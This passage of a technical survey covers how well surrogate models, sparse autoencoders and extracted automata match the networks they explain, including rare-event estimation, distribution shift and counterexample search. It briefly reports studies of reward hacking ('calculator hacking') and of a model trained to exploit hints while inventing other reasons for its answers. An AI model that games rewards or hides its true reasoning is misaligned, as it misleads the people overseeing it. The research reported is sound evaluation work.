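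### Average-case and worst-case fidelity

Let *d*(*x*) be the gap between the two models' outputs on input *x*. Average-case fidelity means that the expected gap is small for inputs drawn from a distribution *D*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[d(x)] \le \varepsilon.$$

Worst-case fidelity means that the gap is never larger than δ on a set *S*:

$$d(x) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

The agreement rate, R² and mean KL divergence are all average-case scores. For example, a surrogate with a mean KL divergence of 0.003 could have a divergence of 3 on one prompt in 1,000 and match the network exactly on the rest.

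Percentile bounds lie between the two. They limit how often the gap exceeds δ:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[d(x) > \delta] \le \alpha.$$

Since gaps can't be negative, an average-case bound implies a percentile bound with α = ε/δ. For example, if the mean gap is 0.001, at most 1% of inputs can have a gap above 0.1. A test can give a much tighter bound. If none of 10,000 independent samples has a gap above 0.1, then by the rule of three, at most about 0.03% of inputs have such a gap, with 95% confidence. Researchers can also compute such bounds for circuits.

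A percentile bound puts no limit on the size of the gap in the remaining 0.03% of cases. It also depends on *D*, so it can fail when the inputs change. Worst-case fidelity has neither problem as long as the inputs stay within *S*. But establishing it for a large set requires a certificate, because a single input that sampling missed could violate it.

### Local explanations from a finite sample

Some local surrogates rely on very little data. LIME can generate as many variations of an input as needed, but methods such as MAPLE reuse one fixed dataset for every explanation and give more weight to the points near the input being explained. If the neighbourhood is narrow, an explanation may fit a handful of points well and fail on new ones nearby.

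Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, derived a bound on this error. Their measure, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF), takes a real input *x* and a random point *x′* near it, and computes the squared error when the explanation fitted at *x′* predicts *f*(*x*). Despite the name, lower is better. For a dataset *S* of *m* points, the bound has the form

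$$\text{test MNF} \le \text{training MNF} + O(\rho_S \, \hat R_S \ln m).$$

The factor *R̂* measures how well the class of explanations can fit random labels, and typically shrinks like 1/√*m*. ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, and ranges from 1 when they are identical to √*m* when they are completely separate. If they are separate, the two factors cancel and more data doesn't help. Wider neighbourhoods reduce ρ, but a simple explanation fits them less well, so the training MNF rises.

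On several small regression datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which ρ grew only like *m*^0.2 and MNF did not rise sharply. Ignoring the logarithm, the last term of the bound then shrinks like *m*^−0.3, so halving it takes about ten times as much data. They warn that the neighbourhoods may barely overlap for images, which would make this term too large to be useful.

Even a good bound of this kind is an average-case result. It doesn't guarantee that the explanation for any particular customer is accurate.

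### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem low-probability estimation. If an output's probability is far below 1/*n*, *n* samples will almost certainly contain no example of it, so we can't use them to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

One solution, importance sampling, is to make the event more common and then correct for having done so. Instead of sampling outputs *y* from the original's distribution *p*, one samples them from an altered distribution *q* and computes

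$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ harmful}].$$

If 50 of 500 samples are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely under *q* as under *p*, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁴. At that rate, sampling directly from *p* would produce an average of one harmful output per 10,000 runs.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) obtained the sampling distribution *q* by adding to the model's activations a vector that makes harmful answers more likely. They estimated probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, and overall needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

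They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. A surrogate could match the model's most likely answer to every request and still leave out nearly all of the harmful behaviour.

Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million ordinary random samples. They reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by learning which values of the variables tended to cause failures and sampling those more often. Models that were all more than 99.9% accurate differed in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4.

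*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rarest events so far, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Its method changes the model's weights to obtain *q* and needs no examples of the event to start from. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in the paper's most verifiable setting, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples each on GPT-2 small, 95% of the estimates for a typical event of this rarity were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

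Importance sampling can also give a wrong estimate without any sign of error. Suppose a model can produce a harmful answer in two ways, one with probability 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the other with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷. If *q* makes the first common but leaves the second rare, nearly every run will find only the first. The estimates will agree at about 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true probability. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't certify from the observed samples that *q* covers the unobserved paths.

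Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that can estimate an event's probability without finding an example of it. They estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen token the top prediction of a small transformer with one, two or four layers. They used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs. The method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so *n* real activations yield *n*² artificial ones.

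QLD did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods like QLD where searching for inputs is hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for such zeros using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

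Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the event in stages, each fairly likely given the one before. For example, six stages with a probability of one in ten each give an overall probability of one in a million. The method matched or beat QLD when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, but QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more. An underestimate is the more dangerous error when the claim is that some harm is rare, so a method that tends to overestimate may be better.

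Estimating in stages also works when only the model's answers are available. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 runs per estimate. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results are for comparing models and don't show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

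These methods could also help test surrogates. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like, and importance sampling can do some of both. If it finds inputs on which *f* is harmful, one can run *g* on them too. The weighted share of these cases that *g* reproduces then estimates its fidelity on harmful behaviour, although this score leaves out any cases that the sampling misses.

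### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of uses. They start from each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. A query with *p* = 1% will usually look safe when tried once. But even tiny probabilities add up, so a million queries, each with *p* = 10⁻⁶, together have a 63% chance of producing the behaviour at least once.

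The forecast converts each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is nearly linear in ψ once ψ is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

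The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, and that the line continues beyond the test data. A few unusual queries could make it fail. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one of the 25 versions raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

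*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, compares forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates seen after release. The forecasts came from having a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behaved, and not to changes in what users wrote.

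Before checking the results, they also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more, the lowest rate they expected to detect. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate takes about 100,000 conversations with no misaligned behaviour of that kind, even if the audit catches every case. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, a behaviour just below this threshold would occur nearly 300 times a day.

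## Does the agreement hold when the inputs change?

Agreement rates, and the bounds based on them, apply only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. But people want to use surrogates on future inputs, such as next year's loan applicants or prompts not yet written. Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the inputs used to fit or test a surrogate and the inputs people later use it on. It can make both the surrogate and the network less accurate, but it lowers fidelity only if they agree less often.

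In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the agreement holds when the inputs change. They used small transformers, for which they could control exactly which inputs were new.

### A transformer that matches brackets

Their main experiment used a Dyck language, an artificial language whose sentences consist only of correctly nested brackets. For example, ([])[] is a valid sentence but ([)] isn't. This version had 20 types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of 10, so at most ten brackets could be open at once. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

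The network is a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained on 200,000 sentences. It seems to have learned roughly the method a programmer would choose. The first layer works out the nesting depth at each position. In the second layer, each position produces a query and a key, both lists of 32 numbers, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. Queries and keys encode depth, so the model can find the most recent bracket at the current depth, which is the one it needs to close.

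Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer in three ways. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the queries and keys vary most, and the simplified model keeps only the first few. Clustering sorts the queries and keys into groups and replaces each with the centre of its group. They fitted both methods to 1,000 training sentences. One-hot attention needs no data, because it puts all the attention on the best-matching position.

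The original network was perfectly accurate when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training but the bracket types were different. It was almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on sentences with deeper nesting than in training.

The SVD model kept only four of the 32 dimensions, yet it made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures, the two differed considerably, even though the original was still almost always right. Clustering produced a similar gap. Using these surrogates to predict how the original would handle new sentences would therefore have underestimated its accuracy.

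One-hot attention matched the original well on both familiar and unfamiliar structures, but on deeper nesting it had the opposite problem and was slightly more accurate than the original. At these depths, the original often gave the most attention to the correct bracket but also gave some to other brackets, which one-hot attention can't do. So even if we know that a surrogate will diverge on new inputs, we may not know whether it will make the original look better or worse than it is.

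At familiar depths, the original model and an eight-dimensional SVD model tended to make the same mistake, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. Beyond depth ten their errors diverged, and the SVD model failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

But not all of the gap was due to distribution shift. Long structures almost never repeat by chance, so the sentences with familiar structures were short, with a maximum length of 30. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sentences from the training distribution, almost all had unfamiliar structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unfamiliar sentences. The score of nearly 100% therefore came from an unusually easy part of the training distribution. The more deeply nested sentences are a clearer case of shift, since the training data had no nesting deeper than ten levels.

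### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They applied SVD to one head at a time and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which weren't in the training data. Deeper nesting in Java had no discernible effect on agreement. Friedman and colleagues suggest this is because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

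The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one attention head in particular reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to be part of an induction circuit, the mechanism that continues A B C A B with C. Friedman and colleagues think gaps are largest when a model has to use one particular feature precisely, as in copying a name, and smaller when several nearby clues suggest the same answer.

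In another test, models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. New combinations with the verb "jump" produced no discernible gap, but longer sequences produced a small but consistent one. All of these models were small and were simplified one component at a time, and Friedman and colleagues note that simplifying a whole circuit might have a larger effect.

### Why a fitted simplification can fail on new data

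SVD ranks directions by how much the fitting data varies along them. Suppose activations vary along two directions, with variances of 99 and 1. A surrogate that drops the second direction has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of only 1%. If new inputs raise the variance along that direction to 50, the same surrogate has an FVU of 50/149, or 34%.

Friedman and colleagues saw signs of this in the bracket model. When they plotted queries and keys from deeper sentences along the directions fitted to shallower ones, the new depths were less clearly separated. The model may distinguish these depths along directions that the SVD dropped because the shallower sentences hardly varied along them.

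Fitting the surrogate to more varied data would help in such cases, but not completely. A method that ranks features by variance may still drop one the network relies on if that feature is weak in the fitting data, for instance because it is rare. In the bracket model, whether the depth was odd or even was a prominent feature, and the exact depth was a finer one. On short sentences with unfamiliar structures, the simplified models often attended to a position that was wrong by an even number of places, because they had kept the odd-even distinction but lost some of the information about exact depth.

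Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem because their training also rewards reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that this training favours the most frequent features. Even in its simplest test, on artificial data, one type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features used to generate the data.

A low FVU can also hide large errors along the less prominent directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the score into a part for the single most dominant direction and a part for everything else:

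$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\parallel} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\perp},$$

where *w* is the dominant direction's share of the variance. If *w* is 95% and the autoencoder reconstructs that direction perfectly, a total FVU of 2% means an FVU of 40% for everything else. On new inputs that differ mainly in those other respects, the total could rise towards 40% even if the autoencoder handled each direction as well as before.

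### How fast disagreement can grow

It is possible to limit the damage if the new distribution, *Q*, isn't too different from the old one, *P*. Suppose that no input is more than *B* times as likely under *Q* as under *P*. Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the original *f* and the surrogate *g* disagree gives

$$\Pr_Q[f \neq g] = \sum_{x:\, f(x) \neq g(x)} Q(x) \;\le\; B \sum_{x:\, f(x) \neq g(x)} P(x) = B \,\Pr_P[f \neq g].$$

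For continuous inputs, *B* bounds the ratio of the two densities. The same argument works for an average gap such as mean KL divergence. If a bank's surrogate tree disagrees with its network on 0.1% of last year's applicants, and no kind of applicant becomes more than five times as common, the two will disagree on at most 0.5% of this year's applicants. The rate reaches 0.5% only if all the disagreements involve applicants who became five times as common.

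No finite *B* exists if *Q* includes inputs that never occur under *P*. The two models could agree on every old input and disagree on every new one. If such inputs make up a share *u* of *Q*, and *B* applies to the rest, the bound becomes

$$\Pr_Q[f \neq g] \le B \,\Pr_P[f \neq g] + u.$$

The limit is 2.5% if *B* = 5, the old disagreement rate is 0.1% and 2% of applicants come from a group the bank has never served. In the bracket experiment, every sentence nested more than ten levels deep was new in this sense, so no score on the training distribution could have given a limit on the disagreement for those sentences.

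*B* can be very large for text even when the shift looks mild. If each token can be up to 1.1 times as likely as before, given the tokens that precede it, a 100-token text can be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely. A surrogate that matched the original on 99.99% of the old texts would have no useful guarantee on the new ones.

*B* is also difficult to estimate, because it depends on inputs that haven't arrived yet. A bank can calculate how many times as common applicants under 25 are as they were last year, but using that ratio as *B* assumes that the mix of people within that age group hasn't changed.

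### Surrogates fitted to artificial inputs

Some surrogates face a distribution shift from the start because the inputs used to fit them don't resemble real ones. To explain how a classifier treats a document, LIME fits a surrogate to copies of it with random words deleted. Real documents rarely look like this, so the surrogate may describe how the classifier treats texts it will never receive.

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, compared the variations LIME generates of a document with similar real documents. For each of 717 newsgroup posts about atheism or Christianity, they used a statistical test of whether the variations and the nearest training posts could come from the same distribution. With 20 or more neighbours, the test detected a difference for all 717 posts. The classifier's outputs on the two samples also differed for 72%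 of posts with 20 neighbours and for all but one with 100.

These tests become more sensitive with larger samples, so they show that a difference exists but not that it is large enough to spoil an explanation. More directly, Rahnama and Boström judged the fidelity of the LIME surrogates to be little better than random, and found that in some cases it was lower where the shift was greater. Their results for images are harder to interpret because they compared altered copies of one picture with random pictures of the same predicted class, which we would expect to differ anyway.

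They suggest fitting the surrogate to real examples near the one being explained. This removes the artificial inputs but brings back the problem Li and colleagues analysed, that a narrow neighbourhood may contain only a few real points.

A global surrogate has the same problem when its builders can't see the training data, for example because it is confidential. They may then query the network with random inputs and fit a tree to its outputs. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from credit-card lending, in which a tree fitted this way predicted that no client would default if last month's payment was above 373,000, whatever their payment history. The tree's fidelity on the real data was low, but someone without that data couldn't have measured it.

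Random queries can almost always fail to resemble real customers. Suppose a network uses 20 features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and real customers are spread evenly over the middle half of every range. The chance that a uniformly random query resembles a real customer is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. In the density bound, *B* is about a million. A tree could therefore agree with the network on 99.9999% of random queries and disagree with it on nearly every real customer.

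Marton and colleagues avoid querying the network by training a second network, called an I-Net, to convert the first one's weights into a decision tree. This worked better than random queries when the first network's training data was unavailable, but the I-Net needs its own training examples. Marton and colleagues made these by training many networks on artificial data. They drew the data from several kinds of distribution because uniform data alone might produce an I-Net that fails on realistic networks. How well the I-Net works therefore depends on how well the networks it was trained on represent the real one.

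They also argue that a surrogate should match the network mainly where data is common, and that its behaviour on inputs that don't occur in reality matters less. That is reasonable for explaining ordinary decisions, but an input absent from last year's data may occur next year, or someone may construct it on purpose.

### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar text

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model on simple stories without typos, then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations for the same stories. They added typos to a growing share of the words and counted the different features that became active. The count rose almost steadily, and when every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the autoencoder for layer 6.

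They also calculated an energy score for each activation *x*:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat x\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by *s*, the median error on the training data. The second term sums the feature activations *z*, giving more weight to features that were rarely active in training (*p* is the share of training examples on which a feature was active). With typos in half the words, the mean score rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7.

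Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the language model infers from unfamiliar text. But the autoencoder may instead need more features to describe activations unlike those it was trained on. Both models were trained using only clean stories, so both explanations are plausible, and the energy score can't distinguish between them.

Users can still treat a high score as a sign that an input is unlike the surrogate's training data. The sign is weaker for mild shifts. When 20% of words had typos, the scores overlapped substantially with those for clean text.

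New combinations of familiar concepts are another kind of shift. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known concepts so they could check whether an autoencoder had found the right ones. In a simple version of their test, the training data contains concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. An autoencoder can then use signs of concept 2 to detect concept 1, and this method fails when 1 appears with 3.

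The information needed to handle the new combinations was present. A slower method, which searches for the best sparse explanation of each input separately, let a classifier reach about 97% accuracy on them when the method was given the true directions of the concepts. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did worse than ones that used the raw activations, however much training data the autoencoders had. Replacing only the part of the autoencoder that selects active features didn't help much, because the directions the autoencoder had learned were already substantially wrong before the new combinations exposed the problem.

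Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only partly extend this to real language models. On Gemma-2-2B, the slower method, now using directions it had learned itself, beat the autoencoder on all eight text-classification datasets, averaging 95.8% accuracy against 94.6%. But these datasets didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, and the researchers knew of no public benchmark for natural text that did.

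Other results are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that their performance varied greatly between unfamiliar datasets. On one of these datasets, a few features did as well as a linear classifier trained on the raw activations, but that classifier did badly on another.

The most favourable evidence comes from image models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), one common type of autoencoder reconstructed activations well on unfamiliar images, so reconstruction doesn't always fail when the inputs change. The paper also reports that autoencoder features generalised better than the original model's representations when used to classify images. This is useful for classification but isn't evidence of fidelity. One-hot attention also outperformed the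 original on more deeply nested brackets, even though it no longer matched the original's behaviour well there.

Overall, the newer work supports Friedman and colleagues' finding that a good score on familiar data may not carry over to unfamiliar data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) concludes that training for reconstruction doesn't explicitly guarantee how features behave outside the training distribution. But none of these papers repeats the most direct test, which is to run a full replacement model on familiar and unfamiliar text and compare how often it picks the same next token as the original.

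Mao and colleagues report high match rates, but they tested only 50 prompts per task, from the same narrow templates as the circuits, so their results don't show whether the agreement holds when the inputs change.

### When the original model changes

The inputs can also stay the same while the network changes. Developers fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose) and compress them, and training a new surrogate each time is expensive. If *f′* is the new version of *f*, an old surrogate *g* can disagree with *f′* only where *f′* differs from *f* or *f* differs from *g*. Therefore

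$$\Pr[f' \neq g] \le \Pr[f' \neq f] + \Pr[f \neq g].$$

Both terms on the right are easy to measure, but the first can be large. The reasoning model in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* picks a different top token from its base model 39.2% of the time, so even a perfect copy of the base model would be a poor surrogate for the reasoning model.

A small change in activations can also greatly alter what a surrogate shows. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and analysed them with sparse autoencoders trained on the original. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, never fell below 0.96 between the activations before and after fine-tuning. But the similarity between the autoencoder's features before and after fell to 0.557 in layer 22 when the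 model was trained on a logic task.

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by √(2 × 0.04), or about 28%, of that length. Each of these features is also zero until its input passes a threshold, so a modest change can switch it on or off. Chopra takes the drop as a sign that fine-tuning rewrote specific concepts in the model. But similarity between features doesn't measure how well the old autoencoder describes the new model. That depends on how well it reconstructs the new model's activations.

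Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, measured reconstruction on models compressed by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also uses the typical strength of each weight's input. The table shows how well an autoencoder trained on the intact Gemma 3 1B reconstructed the activations of the pruned versions. It also gives each version's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

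| Version of Gemma 3 1B | FVU of the old autoencoder | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.011 | 64.2 |
| Magnitude, 30% removed | 0.024 | 333 |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | 0.077 | over 1,000,000 |
| Wanda, 30% removed | 0.016 | 822 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 0.024 | 34,020 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing autoencoders up to moderate levels of pruning, but the perplexities suggest more caution. With half its weights removed by Wanda, the model could barely predict text, yet the autoencoder still explained 97.6% of the variance in its activations, an FVU of 0.024. Magnitude pruning at 30% gave the same FVU but about a hundredth of the perplexity. A low FVU on a changed model therefore doesn't show that the model still behaves like the original, or that an explanation of the original's behaviour still applies. The autoencoder for Gemma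 2 2B had a higher FVU before pruning, 0.267, which rose to 0.373 with Wanda and 0.533 with magnitude pruning at 50%.

Some researchers use a surrogate's failures to find out what training changed. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a version of Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. It was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without, and it never mentioned the hints. Cross-layer transcoders trained on the unmodified model reconstructed the modified one poorly in layers 20 to 23, which suggests that the extra training added computation there.

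The transcoders couldn't show what that computation did. The hint-specific part of the signal was about a tenth as large as the total change, most of which could have come from harmless differences such as answer format. Singhal and Kumar also found a correlation of 0.971 between the reconstruction failures on correct and incorrect hints, which they take as proof that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever answer they suggest. But if most of the change has nothing to do with hints, the correlation would probably be high anyway.

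A more reliable approach is to fit a new surrogate to the difference between the two models. The transcoder adapters for the reasoning model leave the base model's MLPs in place and learn only what fine-tuning added to them. The researchers first gave the base model all of the reasoning model's other parts, such as its attention layers. Without the adapters, this combined model's top token differed from the reasoning model's in 28.5% of cases. The adapters reduced this to 9.2% with an average of ten active features per layer, while transcoders that replace a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200.

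The adapted model also wrote coherent answers thousands of tokens long, and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added on maths and science benchmarks. This is a harder test than predicting single tokens in existing text, because the model has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. The adapters succeed partly because they leave more of the model unexplained. The base model's MLPs still do most of the computation, and they are as hard to interpret as before.

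## What does a deliberate search for disagreements find?

Random tests find disagreements only by chance, but researchers can also search for them deliberately. Finding one is enough to refute a claim of worst-case fidelity, and a good search may need far fewer runs than random sampling.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Let *S* be the set of allowed inputs and *d* a distance between the outputs of the original *f* and the surrogate *g*. The search tries to solve

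$$\max_{x \in S} \; d(f(x), g(x)).$$

For a bank's network and its surrogate tree, *d* could be the difference between their estimates of the chance that an applicant will default, and *S* could exclude impossible applicants, such as people with a negative age. The value of *d* at any input the search returns is a lower bound on the true maximum, and anyone can confirm that value by running both models on the input. But a directed search doesn't measure how common disagreements are, because if it finds fifty, those may be the only fifty that exist.

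The result also depends on *d*, the measure of disagreement. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) compares language models with smaller models trained on their outputs (distillation). Some of its tests use a classifier trained to tell the two models' answers apart, while others compare meanings or safety-relevant decisions. These tests expose different discrepancies, so a surrogate that passes one may fail another.

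The simplest way to search is to draw a large sample, calculate *d* for every input and read those with the highest *d*. This works for any pair of models, and the inputs it finds are as realistic as the sample, but it can't find disagreements outside the sample. Grouping the results helps because a group may show what the surrogate is missing. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches ordinary text for kinds of context in which one language model predicts the next word better than another. One such context is the word "were" in "if you were". The method compares performance, so it could miss contexts in which the two models make different but equally bad predictions.

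If both models are differentiable, one can follow the gradient of *d* instead. Starting from a real applicant, the search changes income, age and other inputs by small amounts in the direction that widens the gap, and returns to the nearest allowed value if it leaves *S*. A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so the search only has to push the network's output up or down while staying in the leaf. Gradient searches can get stuck at a point where every small change narrows the gap, even if a much larger gap exists elsewhere, so they are usually run from many starting points. Text is harder to search because a token can't be changed by a small amount, only replaced with another. The gradient can help choose which replacements to try, but the search still has to test them.

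### Refitting the surrogate to each counterexample

An input on which the two models disagree is also useful training data. One can add it to the surrogate's data, refit, and search again, repeating the cycle until the search finds no more disagreements.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) searches for disagreements between a surrogate and a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal list of numbers as it goes. The networks in the paper classified each sequence as belonging to a language or not. The surrogate was a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which state each symbol leads to. The paper builds it with L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a given sequence, which can be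 answered by running the network. An equivalence query tests whether the current automaton matches the network on every sequence and, if it doesn't, requests a counterexample.

Nobody knows how to answer the second question exactly for a realistic network, so Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer. They built a second automaton by grouping the network's internal states into a few coarse clusters, then looked for sequences on which the two automata disagreed. They checked each of these sequences against the network's own output. If the L* automaton was wrong, the sequence became a counterexample and L* revised its automaton. If the second automaton was wrong, the researchers split one of the clusters and continued.

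Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network, so the surrogate automaton gains states only in response to real disagreements. Weiss and colleagues always used the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the automaton much bigger without making it generalise well. They stopped the process early for some networks, where it would have taken a very long time and produced more than 30,000 states.

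The search also exposed faults in the networks themselves. Some had classified every training and test sequence correctly but misclassified short sequences among the counterexamples, which showed that they hadn't learned the intended rule.

This method needs access to the network's internal states. So does a related one, which extracts grammars for languages with nested brackets from recurrent networks and looks for counterexamples by searching through those states. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, replace that search with random sampling, so that the bracket method also works for transformers and for any model that only returns "accept" or "reject". At the *i*-th equivalence query, they draw

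$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

samples. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that *n* samples all miss this is at most *e*^(−ε*n*), which for this *n* equals δ/2ⁱ. Added up over all rounds, the chance of ever accepting such a surrogate is at most δ. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the first round takes about 3,700 samples and the tenth about 9,900. Later rounds need more because each new surrogate is another chance to pass by luck.

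Their experiments also show how much can depend on the choice of *S*. The original bracket method assumed that the network rejects every sequence whose brackets don't match, and never ran the network on one. Da Silva and Yovine dropped this assumption for a transformer trained on sequences with one type of bracket. The extracted automaton grew from 2 states to as many as 53, because it now had to describe which of the unmatched sequences the transformer accepted. The grammars from the two methods agreed on a random sample of well-formed sequences, so a search limited to such sequences would have found nothing wrong with the two-state surrogate.

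Refitting works well for automata because L* can always add a state to accommodate a counterexample. Other surrogates may lack the capacity to fit a counterexample, or may fit it and become worse on other inputs. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) searched for images on which a compressed classifier disagreed with the original, and used them to repair up to 48.48% of the disagreements. It also cites earlier work in which retraining on such images hardly helped.

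### What an unsuccessful search shows

If a random sample contains no disagreements, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how common they are under the same distribution, but a directed search that finds none gives no such bound because its inputs don't come from a distribution of interest. Weiss and colleagues note that even when their two automata agree completely, the network may still differ from both.

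The significance of finding no disagreements depends on how good the search is. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two chat models with copies running at a different numerical precision. Random search found safety-relevant disagreements in 0% to 2% of cases, while a directed search found them in 68% to 72%. A developer who had tried only the random search would have concluded that the copies were nearly interchangeable with the originals.

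One way to test the search is to plant a disagreement, for example by altering the surrogate's output on a small class of inputs, and check whether the search finds it. If it does, then finding nothing on the unaltered surrogate is more convincing, although any real disagreements may be of a kind that is harder to find.

### Three circuits and a million pairs

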